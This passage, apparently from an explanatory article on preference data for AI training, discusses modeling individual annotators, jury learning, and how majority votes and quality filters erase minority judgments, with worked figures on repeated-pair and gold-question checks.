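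The method works less well for people who gave few labels. On a dataset of Reddit posts that 82 annotators labeled for emotion, the model beat the standard one on two of the six emotions. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, it did better on four. A developer who does the same improves the model but leaves out 29 people and any opinions that only they held.

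Gordon and colleagues let the developer choose whose predicted votes count. Their model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, the way a film service predicts a viewer's rating. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four racial groups. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and combines them. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

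The model in "Jury Learning" predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries to judge toxic comments, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that in the dataset's implicit jury. The moderators' juries changed 14% of the classifications.

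Both methods can restore judgments that a majority vote would have overridden, but they can use only the answers in the dataset. In the earlier pool, 70 of 100 annotators prefer A and 30 prefer B. The table shows the result when a developer gives the smaller group 30% of the jury seats and the model predicts each juror's reports perfectly.

| What happened to the B judgments | B's share of the labels | B's share of the jury's votes |
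|---|---|---|
| A majority vote of five overrode most of them | 16% | 30% |
| A filter removed 18 of the 30 annotators | 15% | 30%, if the other 12 are typical |
| A filter removed all 30 | 0% | 0%, with nobody to fill the seats |
| Half of the B-preferring annotators reported A | 15% | 15% |

In the second row, the judgments of the 12 who stayed stand in for those of the 18 who left, which are still missing. In the last row, the model accurately learns that half of the smaller group chooses A. The developer must also know who belongs to the group. Gender and politics may be on record, but a preference for concise replies usually isn't and has to be inferred from the answers.

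### The lone vote for B

Repeated pairs and gold questions can help explain the lone B vote on the pair where four annotators chose A. Before these checks, the vote had a 71% chance of being an honest minority judgment. The chance rises to 92% if the annotator who cast it gives the same answer twice on at least four of five repeated pairs, and to 98% if they also get at least four of five undisputed gold questions right. An annotator who fails both checks has less than a 1% chance of being careful. These figures assume that careless annotators click at random. Someone who always picks the shorter reply would pass the repeated pairs and could be caught only by gold questions where the longer reply is better.

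When one annotator in five prefers response B to response A, the annotator's reason can change how the requester interprets the vote. If the annotator highlights a wrong date in A, the pair may have a correct answer, and the other four may have missed the mistake. If the annotator writes that A takes three paragraphs to reach the point, the requester can confirm that it does and record a difference of taste. If the annotator also guesses that most people would choose A, that is slight evidence of honest disagreement. ARTICLE needs more than one vote from the annotator, and clustering needs other people who have judged many of the same pairs.

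The ten test answers cover all of an annotator's work, so they add 10% to the cost for an annotator who judges 100 pairs and 40% for one who judges only 25. Testing only the people who dissent would save money but bias the result. In this pool, B has a 34% share when honest and careless votes are counted together. If the requester tests only those who chose B and removes their careless votes, the careless votes for A remain and B's share drops to 27%. Testing everyone brings it to 30%, the true share among careful annotators.
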